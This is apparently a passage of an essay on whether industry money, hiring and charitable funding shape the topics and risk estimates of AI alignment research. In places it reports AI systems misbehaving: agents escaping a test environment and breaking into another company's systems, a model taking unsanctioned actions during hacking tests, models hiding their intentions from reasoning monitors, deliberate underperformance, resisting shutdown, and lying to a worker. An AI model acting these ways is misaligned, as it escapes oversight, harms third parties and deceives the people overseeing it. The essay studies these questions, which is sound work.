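From these figures Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated what they call industrial saturation, the share of articles with a tie to industry through an author, an editor or a reviewer. They had found ties among the authors or editors of 194 articles. For the other 101, they estimated the chance that at least one of two anonymous reviewers had a tie. The result was 79.9%, with a range of 74% to 85%. (If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of a tie, the figure comes out at about 83%.)

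The team concludes that at most one article in five is free of industry influence, but their data support only the weaker claim that at most one in five is free of industry ties. An article about Twitter would count as tied to industry if one of its reviewers had written a paper with a Microsoft employee three years earlier, and it is hard to believe that such a tie usually matters. However, the search also missed many ties. When the team checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

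The audit's most direct evidence of distraction comes from its analysis of topics. A computer sorted the articles into five clusters by the references they shared. Industry ties were about as common in three of the clusters (mental health, social networks and political behaviour) as in the whole collection. They were unusually common in work on why users share misinformation, much of which consists of experiments with false headlines, and unusually rare in work on platform dynamics, the cluster most likely to reveal harm from the platforms' design.

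The misinformation articles received half as many citations each as those on platform dynamics, but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two topics had similar totals. The misinformation work also reached a much larger public. We would expect this pattern if companies were paying for research that blames users, but some of the difference may arise because researchers who model how networks behave have less need for a company's money or cooperation than those who run large experiments.

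Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that their results are consistent with companies turning attention from products to users, but don't prove it. They also acknowledge that even if companies did cause the imbalance, the audit can't show whether their support changed what scientists chose to study or went to scientists who had already chosen those topics, and that they did not examine whether findings are more favourable in industry-tied articles than in independent ones on the same topic.

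## Who funds and employs alignment researchers?

Alignment researchers often depend on companies for more than social media researchers do. Without a company's help, a social media researcher can still survey users or show volunteers invented headlines. Alignment researchers need a salary or a grant, and many need a lot of computing power. Some also need access to a company's unreleased models or its records of how its models behave, which only the company can grant. They also need other researchers to read and cite their work if anyone is to continue it.

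Rough estimates put the field at 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, of whom about 600 did technical research. Even if nobody left in between, almost two-thirds of the 2025 workforce had joined within three years, so the field's make-up depends heavily on who has been paying for new jobs.

### Company payrolls and access

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has 5,300 employees across all jobs, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its research on safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) in-house, rather than paying for it through a charitable fund, because the research has "for-profit value" as well as public benefit.

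The hypothetical manufacturer had nearly the same policy, since it funded whichever groups helped its engineers. Researchers whose work has no commercial use must find money elsewhere, whatever they conclude.

An OpenAI employee described a similar pressure in a discussion of *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on how firms can take risks that their staff would reject. In this employee's experience, alignment work gets a large boost if it might improve a model's abilities or prevent an embarrassing failure in a current product. The employee thought this probably explained why so much of the work concerns the current model rather than the far more capable systems that may follow. The employee added that the same pressure holds back unusual research on capabilities. This is one person's impression.

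Companies also decide who can see what happens inside them. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that OpenAI then called in the nonprofits Redwood Research and METR, and that three of their researchers spent six days on its premises. Other researchers could not have gotten that access through a grant.

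### Charitable money and where it comes from

Redwood itself depends on philanthropy. In November 2025 it received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, for research that includes work on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion to various causes since 2014. It expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026, half of it to global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends.

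Most of Coefficient's money comes from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, so its past grants don't count as philanthropy from Anthropic or OpenAI shares. But Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and Pollard reports that the couple moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Facebook's parent company, Meta, also develops AI. According to Manifund, a charitable funding platform, Coefficient has since directed some investment proceeds to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its AI policy grants independent of any financial interest in the companies affected.

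Far more money may soon come from AI shares. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, an essay from May, added up three sources:

- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. At a valuation of $850 billion, that stake was worth about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. Ransohoff assumed that they owned 13% of a company worth $900 billion, which makes the pledge worth about $90 billion.
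- Anthropic's employees, with the company matching their gifts, might contribute another $60 billion. She scaled this up cautiously from an estimate of $20–40 billion at a much lower valuation.

The total was $370 billion. If the donors gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion. Ransohoff chose 10% because foundations typically pay out 5–9% a year, while donor-advised funds (charitable accounts that individuals can direct) pay out 20–25%. If valuations doubled and donors gave 15%, she thought annual giving could approach $100 billion.

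Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, which makes its part of the estimate easier to check. Most of the newer figures below come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

| Source | Approximate value | Who controls the giving |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion (May valuation) | The foundation |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion (at the offering price of $83 a share) | The seven founders |
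| Anthropic staff's pledged shares and the company's match | $76 billion (at $95 a share) | Individual employees |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion (at $87.64 a share) | Anthropic, which owns the fund |

Excluding the Public Benefit Fund, which did not exist when Ransohoff wrote, the total is now about $410 billion, or $41 billion a year at the spending rate she used. Most of that annual spending may go to causes unrelated to AI, but 1% of it would be $410 million, enough for eleven grants the size of Redwood's.

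Little of the Anthropic money has moved yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027. The founders' pledge dates from January, when *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reported it, but the promises are voluntary and revocable, according to the company's filing for the share sale. Even if the founders gave away 98% of their shares, they could still help direct a bloc with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). A separate trust can appoint most of the board.

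The OpenAI Foundation is already making grants and plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. Wojciech Zaremba leads its work on AI resilience, which covers new problems that more capable AI creates. When the foundation announced his appointment in March, the Associated Press (2026) described him as one of the few OpenAI co-founders still working for the company.

TNW points out that this ties the budget for scrutinising AI companies to the companies' share prices. A crash would cut funding for everyone who relies on such gifts. That alone wouldn't favour either side of a dispute about risk, and groups that had received no AI wealth would lose the least. But a group that expects a gift of shares has an interest in their price.

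### Would staff donors favour some conclusions?

Many of the likely donors share a background in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where charitable money does the most good. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one of the movement's conferences in early 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient.)

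In 2026 a critic within the movement argued that this background could bias the oversight of AI without anyone intending it. The argument has five steps:

1. Effective altruists decided that AI safety was one of the most important causes.
2. That drew people from the movement into AI companies.
3. Some of the companies became enormously valuable and made their employees rich.
4. The employees now give money through advisers and charities that the movement built.
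5. The recipients include organisations that evaluate and oversee the same companies.

According to the critic, groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's continued operation will then grow faster than groups that want it to slow down, stop or submit to outside authority, even if no donor asks a charity to change its findings.

Transformer similarly predicts that little Anthropic money will reach PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older and more pessimistic research group. It also expects little to reach groups that want less regulation and faster development. If so, the donors would select against both ends of the debate, and the effect on the average estimate of risk would depend on which end lost more.

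The critic raised several objections to the argument, and considered the step from many separate donations to anything like capture its weakest. The donors may simply be a community paying for what it believes in. Anthropic employs thousands of people with varied opinions, and drug company employees sometimes donate to critics of the drug industry. The critic replied that donors' choices only need to converge somewhat for the argument to work, and that shared colleagues, advisers and financial interests would probably be enough. The critic also didn't know what safeguards the grant-makers already had, and offered predictions that could prove the argument wrong.

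One reader replied that the critic had overlooked hiring, which determines who becomes a donor, and the critic agreed. The same reader had largely given up on reform after seeing about one such warning a month and no response from the movement's leaders. A reader of Transformer's article agreed that donations to groups that examine the donors' employer deserved attention, but saw little to fear in billions going to well-vetted charities that could save millions of lives.

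The critic's argument combines two effects. The critic warns that dependence makes a charity less able to criticise its donors, which is an influence effect that a firm guarantee of independence might reduce. The critic also predicts that some charities will grow faster than others, which is a composition effect.

Unequal growth can be hard to notice while the total is rising. Suppose funders give $100 million a year to groups whose advice suits AI companies and another $100 million to groups that want development to stop. Staff donors then add $300 million, 80% of it to the first kind. The second kind now receives $160 million, 60% more than before, but its share of the money has fallen from 50% to 32%. If the original funders moved their entire $200 million to the second kind, its share would rise to 52%. The outcome therefore depends on whether other funders notice the gap and want to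 fill it.

### Which papers spread

Citations roughly measure how far a group's methods spread to other researchers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) compared 49,811 papers from leading AI conferences by the funders each paper acknowledged.

| Declared funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
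| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The typical company-funded paper had almost twice as many citations as the typical paper with other funding. This advantage could help a method spread, but the study doesn't show that company funding caused it. Companies may fund researchers who are already prominent, and they also produce tools that papers on many subjects cite, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch.

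Some of the study's other figures overstate the difference. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. Company-funded papers had an h5-index of 570, meaning that 570 of them had at least 570 citations each. The index for papers with other funding was 893, so those papers needed at least 893 citations to count as highly cited. Gnewuch and Ruas also say that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but they base this on a correlation of 0.133. The share of variation is the square of the correlation, or about 1.8%.

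Their title also refers to the "greater insularity" of company-funded research. Company-funded papers cited one another at a rate about two percentage points higher than the average paper cited them. But publicly funded papers and papers with no funding had an even stronger tendency to cite their own kind.

The study's data end in 2022 and cover AI research in general. A paper by a company's own employees may count as unfunded because it acknowledges no funder. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that company-funded AI research attracted more attention, but weak evidence about alignment research in 2026.

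### Who joins and who leaves

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes a hypothetical project with a 10% chance of destroying the world. People's honest estimates of that chance vary. If the company hires only people whose estimates are low enough that they accept the project, its employees will all sincerely support it and all be mistaken. The essay presents this as a possible mechanism and doesn't measure it.

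The OpenAI employee who replied called selective hiring "very real". Many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and those who care a lot often leave, largely because of stress. By this account, most of the selection is self-selection. The employee knew of only one person whose dismissal might count as punishment for acting on such fears, and thought the circumstances were complicated. Another participant objected that a company effectively filters out worried people if it deters them from joining and makes those inside feel sidelined. Self-selection and filtering by the company have the same effect on the average view among staff.

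The average risk estimate among a company's safety researchers can change quickly as people leave and join. Suppose a company has 100 of them. Fifty put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, thirty at 20% and twenty at 50%, so the average is 18.5%. If ten of those at 50% resign, the average among the other 90 is 15%. The company then hires 110 people to double its original team, but nobody with an estimate of 50% applies. If the recruits are split between 5% and 20% in the same ratio as the original staff, the average falls to about 12.6%.

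The resignations alone wouldn't change the field's average if all ten people stayed in the field. But they would change who can study unreleased models and whom a journalist or regulator hears from when asking the company's experts.

Several people left in this way in 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after four months, and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he left two months before he would have owned his first shares. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that pressure to race would force it to. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

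Later that month Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, advised employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. If the most worried employees took his advice, those who remained would be less worried on average. The advice might still be right, because people outside can speak more freely and work for organisations that oversee the companies. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views, and he may well have reached more people by leaving than he could have by staying.

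Leaving can be expensive. Fore reported in February that OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per worker. Anthropic's donation scheme may also make it harder for generous people to leave. According to Canelakes, the company matches newer employees' gifts one for one and longer-serving employees' gifts three for one. If a new employee left and gave up $1 million in shares that she had meant to donate, her chosen charities could therefore lose $2 million.

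AI companies may still employ many people who are worried about AI, despite these departures. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A company may attract unusually worried people and still select for those who believe that building AI is the best response. Its staff would then give high estimates of the danger but recommend a narrow range of remedies.

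Another participant in the discussion of the essay at least partly defended that belief. Employees may reasonably stay if they expect their company to use its power better than whichever company would replace it. The same participant found it worrying that people at so many companies believe this about their own. If two companies would replace each other, their employees can't both be right.

### Money and careers outside the companies

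Public and non-profit bodies are the main declared funders of AI research generally. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, they supported 51% of the papers, companies supported 10%, and the rest named no funder. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. However, publicly funded researchers often leave public institutions. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study in which a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry.

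Governments also run AI safety institutes, but Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has said that those in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep staff. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he argues that philanthropy should help build safeguards because governments move more slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Berger has a stake in that argument, since Semafor expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new AI wealth.

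Foundations with older fortunes, including Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan, have begun to fund work on AI safety and governance. Some recipients also restrict whose money they accept. METR, for example, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Coefficient has acknowledged that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and in October 2025 it asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

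Anthropic's employees could fund some alignment research themselves. About half of them take part in the donation scheme, so there are roughly 2,650 potential donors. If they choose independently, people doing unusual research will have many more places to apply for money than they do now. But the field will still depend on a handful of people's judgement if most donors follow the same few advisers, who would then influence how much larger sums are spent.

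## Which threat models does alignment research favour?

Funders and employers in alignment research usually choose between projects, most of which start from a threat model, rather than directly between high and low estimates of risk. Some threat models, if true, mean that a company should add filters, run more tests and improve its training, while others mean that it should stop, or give up some of its power or profits. A threat model is industry-compatible if its recommended response lets companies keep building and selling the product.

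| Threat model | Usual remedy | Can companies carry on? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders misuse the product | Filters, account bans, monitoring of users | Yes |
| The AI system misbehaves in ways that tests reveal and training removes | Tests before release, more training | Yes |
| No known method makes very capable AI safe | Stop until someone finds one | No |
| AI gives a few companies too much power | Outside control of the companies | Only with less freedom |
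| People lose influence as AI takes over their roles | Limits on AI's autonomy, taxes on AI revenue | Yes, but in a smaller market |

The label describes the remedy and has no bearing on whether the threat model is true. If criminals use chatbots to write malware, the danger is real even though banning their accounts is convenient for the company. The belief that no known method is safe would cause trouble for companies, but that isn't evidence for the belief, which may be mistaken.

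The same danger can be compatible or not, depending on what would fix it. Companies can carry on if training removes an AI system's tendency to deceive, but they may have to stop if training teaches it to deceive more carefully. Summerfield and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers monitored models' written reasoning to prevent cheating. The results suggested that the models had learned to leave their real intentions out of that reasoning.

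*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), applies similar reasoning to a whole company. In his view, Anthropic looks great if the problems are difficult but its approaches can solve them, and things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. People who think Anthropic's approaches can solve the problems presumably find it easier to work there.

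The threat model in the table's last row comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and most states rely on taxes from people who work. If AI does the work, a state that taxes AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that keep people in charge would also lose to firms that don't, which is itself a selection argument. Better alignment of individual systems wouldn't solve the problem, because people would lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

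Their proposals include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI ownership of assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue. They expect companies to look for ways around these rules because the rules sacrifice value, and they regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. A company could sell some of the other things they propose, such as AI delegates that speak for people's interests. The threat model is also disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms behind such scenarios, which assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power.

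Better alignment could even make the concentration of power worse, since an AI system that reliably obeys its owner makes the owner more powerful.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Automated AI research is the least comfortable of these for the company, because an obvious response to AI that speeds up its own development is to slow down. The report does not include concentration of power or gradual disempowerment among its threats. They may not belong in a report on the dangers of particular models, but such reports also help set the agenda for outside reviewers.

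### What companies and universities publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They used a keyword search and then an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and a model to sort these into eight categories. They credited each institution on a joint paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

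By this count, about one in six of the companies' papers and one in eight of the universities' papers were on safety and reliability, so the companies did not neglect safety as a whole. But they increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came to be done mainly at universities.

A separate keyword search covered risks that arise once people use a product. The percentages below are shares of all generative AI papers from each side.

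| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medical settings | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| All eight subjects searched | 67 (4.4%) | 217 (6.1%) |

Companies gave accuracy twice the share that universities did, and gave misinformation about a third of the universities' share. This is what one would expect if usefulness to the product decided which work grew, because customers notice wrong answers, whereas misinformation mostly harms people who aren't customers. The numbers are small, though, and universities may study medicine more because many of them have medical schools. Companies and universities hardly differed on flattery and persuasion, where a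 company might have most to hide.

Strauss and colleagues also report that, in their occasional disclosures about risk, the companies focus almost entirely on malicious use and ignore harm from ordinary commercial use. Anthropic, for example, reported that people had used Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and political bot networks. These harms are real, and remedying them is compatible with the company's business.

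The counts don't divide neatly into compatible and incompatible threat models. "Alignment" in this study covers making a chatbot more helpful, which is product development, as well as deception and power-seeking by AI systems. The category could therefore include both a paper on making a model more polite and a paper arguing that nobody can control it. Strauss and colleagues blame the shift on commercial incentives and a philosophy that emphasises unlikely but catastrophic events.

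Universities also emphasise testing before release. When the team used two AI models to sort the testing papers, only about 15–35% were classed as dealing substantively with products in use, and the split was similar for companies and universities. The study leaves out non-profits such as Redwood and MIRI, which probably do much of the work on incompatible threat models. It can also count only what companies publish. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because it was withholding more of its research.

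A field can change topics without changing its estimate of risk. If thirty researchers who all put the risk at 20% move from one topic to another, the field's average stays at 20%. A researcher who thinks extinction quite likely may work on tests because she knows how to build them, and her estimate may rise if they reveal bad behaviour.

A change of topic can still mislead people who judge the danger by the progress they read about. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so the chance of at least one disaster is 19%. Researchers all study the first danger and halve its chance. The overall chance falls only to 14.5%, a reduction of less than a quarter, but every published paper is about the danger they halved.

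### Working where the light is

Strauss and colleagues complain that companies pay too much attention to speculative dangers. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth complains that most of the field avoids the hardest part of those dangers. He compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth illustrates the process with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when the evidence people can see has been tampered with. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical work on governance. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. He produces some toy results, feels that he is making progress, and keeps his funding.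 Anyone can see Bob's results, even though it is hard to measure whether his work makes human survival more likely.

A few rounds of grant renewals can transform a field, even if funders have no opinion about which problems matter. Suppose 100 newcomers start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and funders renew only the grants that have produced something. If 80% of the easy projects and 30% of the hard ones produce something in each round, then after three rounds about 51 people are still working on easy problems and three on hard ones.

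Alice's departure could also affect estimates of risk. Learning that a problem is harder than she thought probably makes her more worried, and she leaves technical research at just that point. The remaining technical researchers are disproportionately people who have not had this experience. The wider field still includes her opinion, however, because she now works on governance.

Wentworth describes a version of this process specific to AI companies. The head of a company wants to win the race to build human-level AI but also needs a safety strategy, either for show or out of honest concern. One expert's view implies that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, but another's can, with some effort, be used to justify racing, so the second becomes the company's official view. The version that spreads among the staff is even more favourable to racing than the expert's own.

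Wentworth assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong problems and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. The essay therefore offers an explanation for a bias without showing that the bias exists. Wentworth acknowledges that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on.

Many readers of Wentworth's essay thought researchers were working on the right problems. One reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting, or choosing problems because they are easy, is sensible prioritisation, but agreed that people at AI companies have real incentives to think alignment is easy. A participant in the discussion of the essay recalled that language experts had long dismissed neural networks as imitating only the surface of language, and that these supposedly shallow methods then worked. Another pointed out that theorists disagree about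 which problems are the hard ones, so someone who refuses to be distracted may spend years on an irrelevant problem. This participant guessed that such stubbornness had historically done as much damage as streetlighting.

Wentworth replied that every field produces a lot of bad work, but that in alignment the bad work also spreads best. He made a partial exception for interpretability, which he thought might solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

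Interpretability also illustrates how a few employers and funders can set a field's priorities. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in one branch of interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of this work. When a topic's popularity depends on so few decisions, its rise may be due as much to drift as to selection.

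A project's threat model can also change without the researcher noticing. In 2026 a critic in the effective altruism movement described how this happens. A researcher starts out fearing superintelligent AI, needs something to experiment on, and chooses today's chatbots. The work then becomes testing, monitoring and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), much like the work of a company's own safety team. The critic compared this to philanthropists who fear rogue self-driving cars and pay to make current ones safer, which is useful but also leads people to buy more of them.

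Another essay that year spelled out the economic side of the argument. A profit-seeking company will spend on safety until another dollar would earn more if spent on better models, so a donor who funds commercially useful safety work mostly saves the company money. Methods for monitoring today's models may still help with later ones. Neither essay measured how much alignment research fits its description.

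### The case for a bias towards alarm

In the same discussion of Wentworth's essay, one participant doubted that researchers avoid difficulties, arguing that the field rewards people for presenting new ones. An organiser of a theory conference that Wentworth admires defended frightening demonstrations of AI misbehaviour, saying that they probably influence policy a great deal. Such demonstrations are also publishable positive results, which, as the earlier models showed, can spread through a field whether or not they are true.

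Some of the funding may also push in this direction. According to Transformer, American federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field turn to donors motivated by the risks of very powerful AI. A researcher who concluded that these risks were negligible would have little reason to apply. This composition effect favours high estimates of risk, and it began well before AI shares made anyone in the movement rich.

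Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the British government's AI Security Institute, observe that a small group of people, with overlapping author lists, wrote most of the papers on scheming. This group belongs to a tight-knit community that expects human-level AI soon. As far as the team could tell, none of the main studies it examined had yet gone through formal peer review.

They give several examples of how a result can sound more alarming than it is:

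- In a much-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit, and had also done the browsing, because the model couldn't.
- In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The experiment doesn't rule out that models simply tend to follow instructions.
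- When a model has orders both to finish a task and to shut down, and sometimes finishes the task, researchers may report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest running the same test with a harmless conflict, such as contradictory advice about which dessert to recommend.

They attribute the over-interpretation to motivated reasoning, the tendency to find what one hopes or fears to find. That would bias researchers individually. Selection could add to the over-interpretation if worried people are more likely to enter the field, and if researchers with striking results are more likely to attract students and donors.

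Events in 2026 answered part of the criticism. In August the same institute reported on a hacking exercise in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic applies to its publicly released models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations.

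This count comes from tests of hacking ability, which weren't designed to tempt the model into misconduct. The result makes it much harder to argue that alarming behaviour appears only in contrived scenarios. It doesn't establish scheming, since a model can exceed its instructions without hiding anything or pursuing a goal of its own.

### Reviews that a company would not choose

METR needs companies' cooperation but has still published sharp criticism of Anthropic's work, which suggests that companies' influence does not produce only convenient findings. In its August report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with this judgement as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were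 limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Their reason matters more than the rating, because a model that is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm may not stay safe as it improves. The review therefore gives a company little support for carrying on as before. Jurkovic and colleagues also came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, after seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it removed nothing, and they did not change their conclusions.

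In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It came out alongside METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning.

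Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that METR could not hold Anthropic to account because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and, as METR discloses, strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. The later reviews show that these ties did not prevent serious criticism, but they don't show that METR would be free to investigate any threat it liked. Both reviews examine sections of Anthropic's own report, so they test how Anthropic treated threats it had chosen to assess.

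Employees who want to publish unwelcome findings may face more obstacles. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar for claims about how good AI would be was "much, much lower" than the bar for discussing its downsides. Another former employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching drafts for unflattering implications. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper that the company may not release. These are influence effects, and they would bias the published record even if staff opinions varied widely. Two people's recollections can't show how common they are.

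### Alarm that suits a company

AI companies, unlike tobacco companies, often advertise the danger of their products, so an alarming statement is not always evidence against industry selection. Transformer describes their leaders warning that powerful models could have catastrophic consequences, then explaining that they must build a safe version quickly, before someone less careful builds a dangerous one. Some of these leaders are surely sincere about the danger, as Coxon said the people building AI are. But a high estimate of risk combined with this remedy is industry-compatible, and may even be a reason to give the company more money.

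A bias towards alarm therefore need not cancel out a bias towards remedies that suit companies. Researchers could exaggerate how often current models scheme and also neglect remedies that companies can't adopt without shrinking. Their papers would then describe frightening behaviour and recommend better tests, more monitoring and further training, all of which companies already want.

The evidence that the field leans towards certain topics is better than the evidence that its risk estimates lean in one direction. Strauss and colleagues counted papers and found that the companies' safety research had moved towards alignment and testing, but their categories are too broad to show how much of it is industry-compatible. Wentworth argues that easy problems crowd out hard ones, which is plausible but unmeasured. Summerfield and colleagues identify real faults in papers on scheming, but their examples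 come from a small literature that predates the incidents of 2026. None of these works compares the risk estimates of researchers who hold different threat models, so they can't show whether selection has made the field too worried or not worried enough.

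## How could selection be told apart from learning?

If alignment researchers gave lower estimates of risk on average in 2030 than in 2025, the two averages couldn't show whether any individual researcher had become less worried. That would require records of who gave each estimate, when they joined or left the field, and who was paying them. Learning, selection and influence would leave different patterns in those records.

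| Explanation | Who accounts for the change | When it happens | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | The same people, who change their minds | After a particular result or event, whoever employs them | Only people with one kind of funding change |
| Selection | Different people | As some enter or leave, and some groups outgrow others | The average moves just as far among those who stayed |
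| Influence | The same people, who change their minds | After they take a job, a grant or shares | They had changed before the money was in prospect |

All three can happen at once, so it is more useful to ask how much each contributes. Dates alone won't always show this. A researcher who lowers her estimate after joining a company may have seen reassuring evidence that outsiders can't see, while one who lowers his estimate before joining may have done so because he hopes for the job. Comparing people who took a job with people who declined the same offer would help, though the two groups may have differed from the start.

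### An example of turnover

A hypothetical field has 100 researchers, whose average estimate of some risk is 20%. Over five years, 40 of them leave and 40 new people join.

| Researchers | Number | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who stay | 60 | 18% | 17% |
| Those who leave | 40 | 23% | – |
| Those who arrive | 40 | – | 10% |
| Whole field | 100 | 20% | 14.2% |

The average falls by 5.8 points. The 60 people who stayed lowered their estimates by one point each, which contributes 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points. Replacing 40 people at 23% with 40 at 10% contributes 0.4 × 13 = 5.2 points. (The Price equation makes a similar split, but these newcomers have no parent group.)

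Taking the steps in order separates the effect of departures from that of arrivals. When the 40 leave, the average among the rest is 18%, a fall of 2 points. The stayers' change of mind lowers it by 1 point to 17%, and the newcomers lower it by another 2.8 points to 14.2%. Changed minds count for more here because the calculation averages them over 60 people instead of 100. By either method, turnover explains most of the fall.

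Even this wouldn't prove that the field had become biased. The newcomers may know more than the people they replaced, perhaps because they trained on newer systems and read about experiments that their predecessors never looked at. If the true risk is 10%, turnover has brought the field closer to the truth, and much of the learning took place before the newcomers were hired.

Records of job applications would help. If everyone who applied averaged 10%, employers didn't create the difference by choosing among applicants, although worried people may have decided not to apply. If applicants averaged 20% and those hired averaged 10%, the difference arose at hiring. The employers might still have picked the best-informed applicants, so it would also help to know whether the people they hired did better than those they rejected on questions with known answers.

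Newcomers who have learned something should also be able to say what it was. Their evidence should move at least some of the 60 stayers who see it. A shift of one point among the stayers suggests that the evidence is weak, that the stayers haven't seen it, or that they are stubborn.

### What surveys by employer have found

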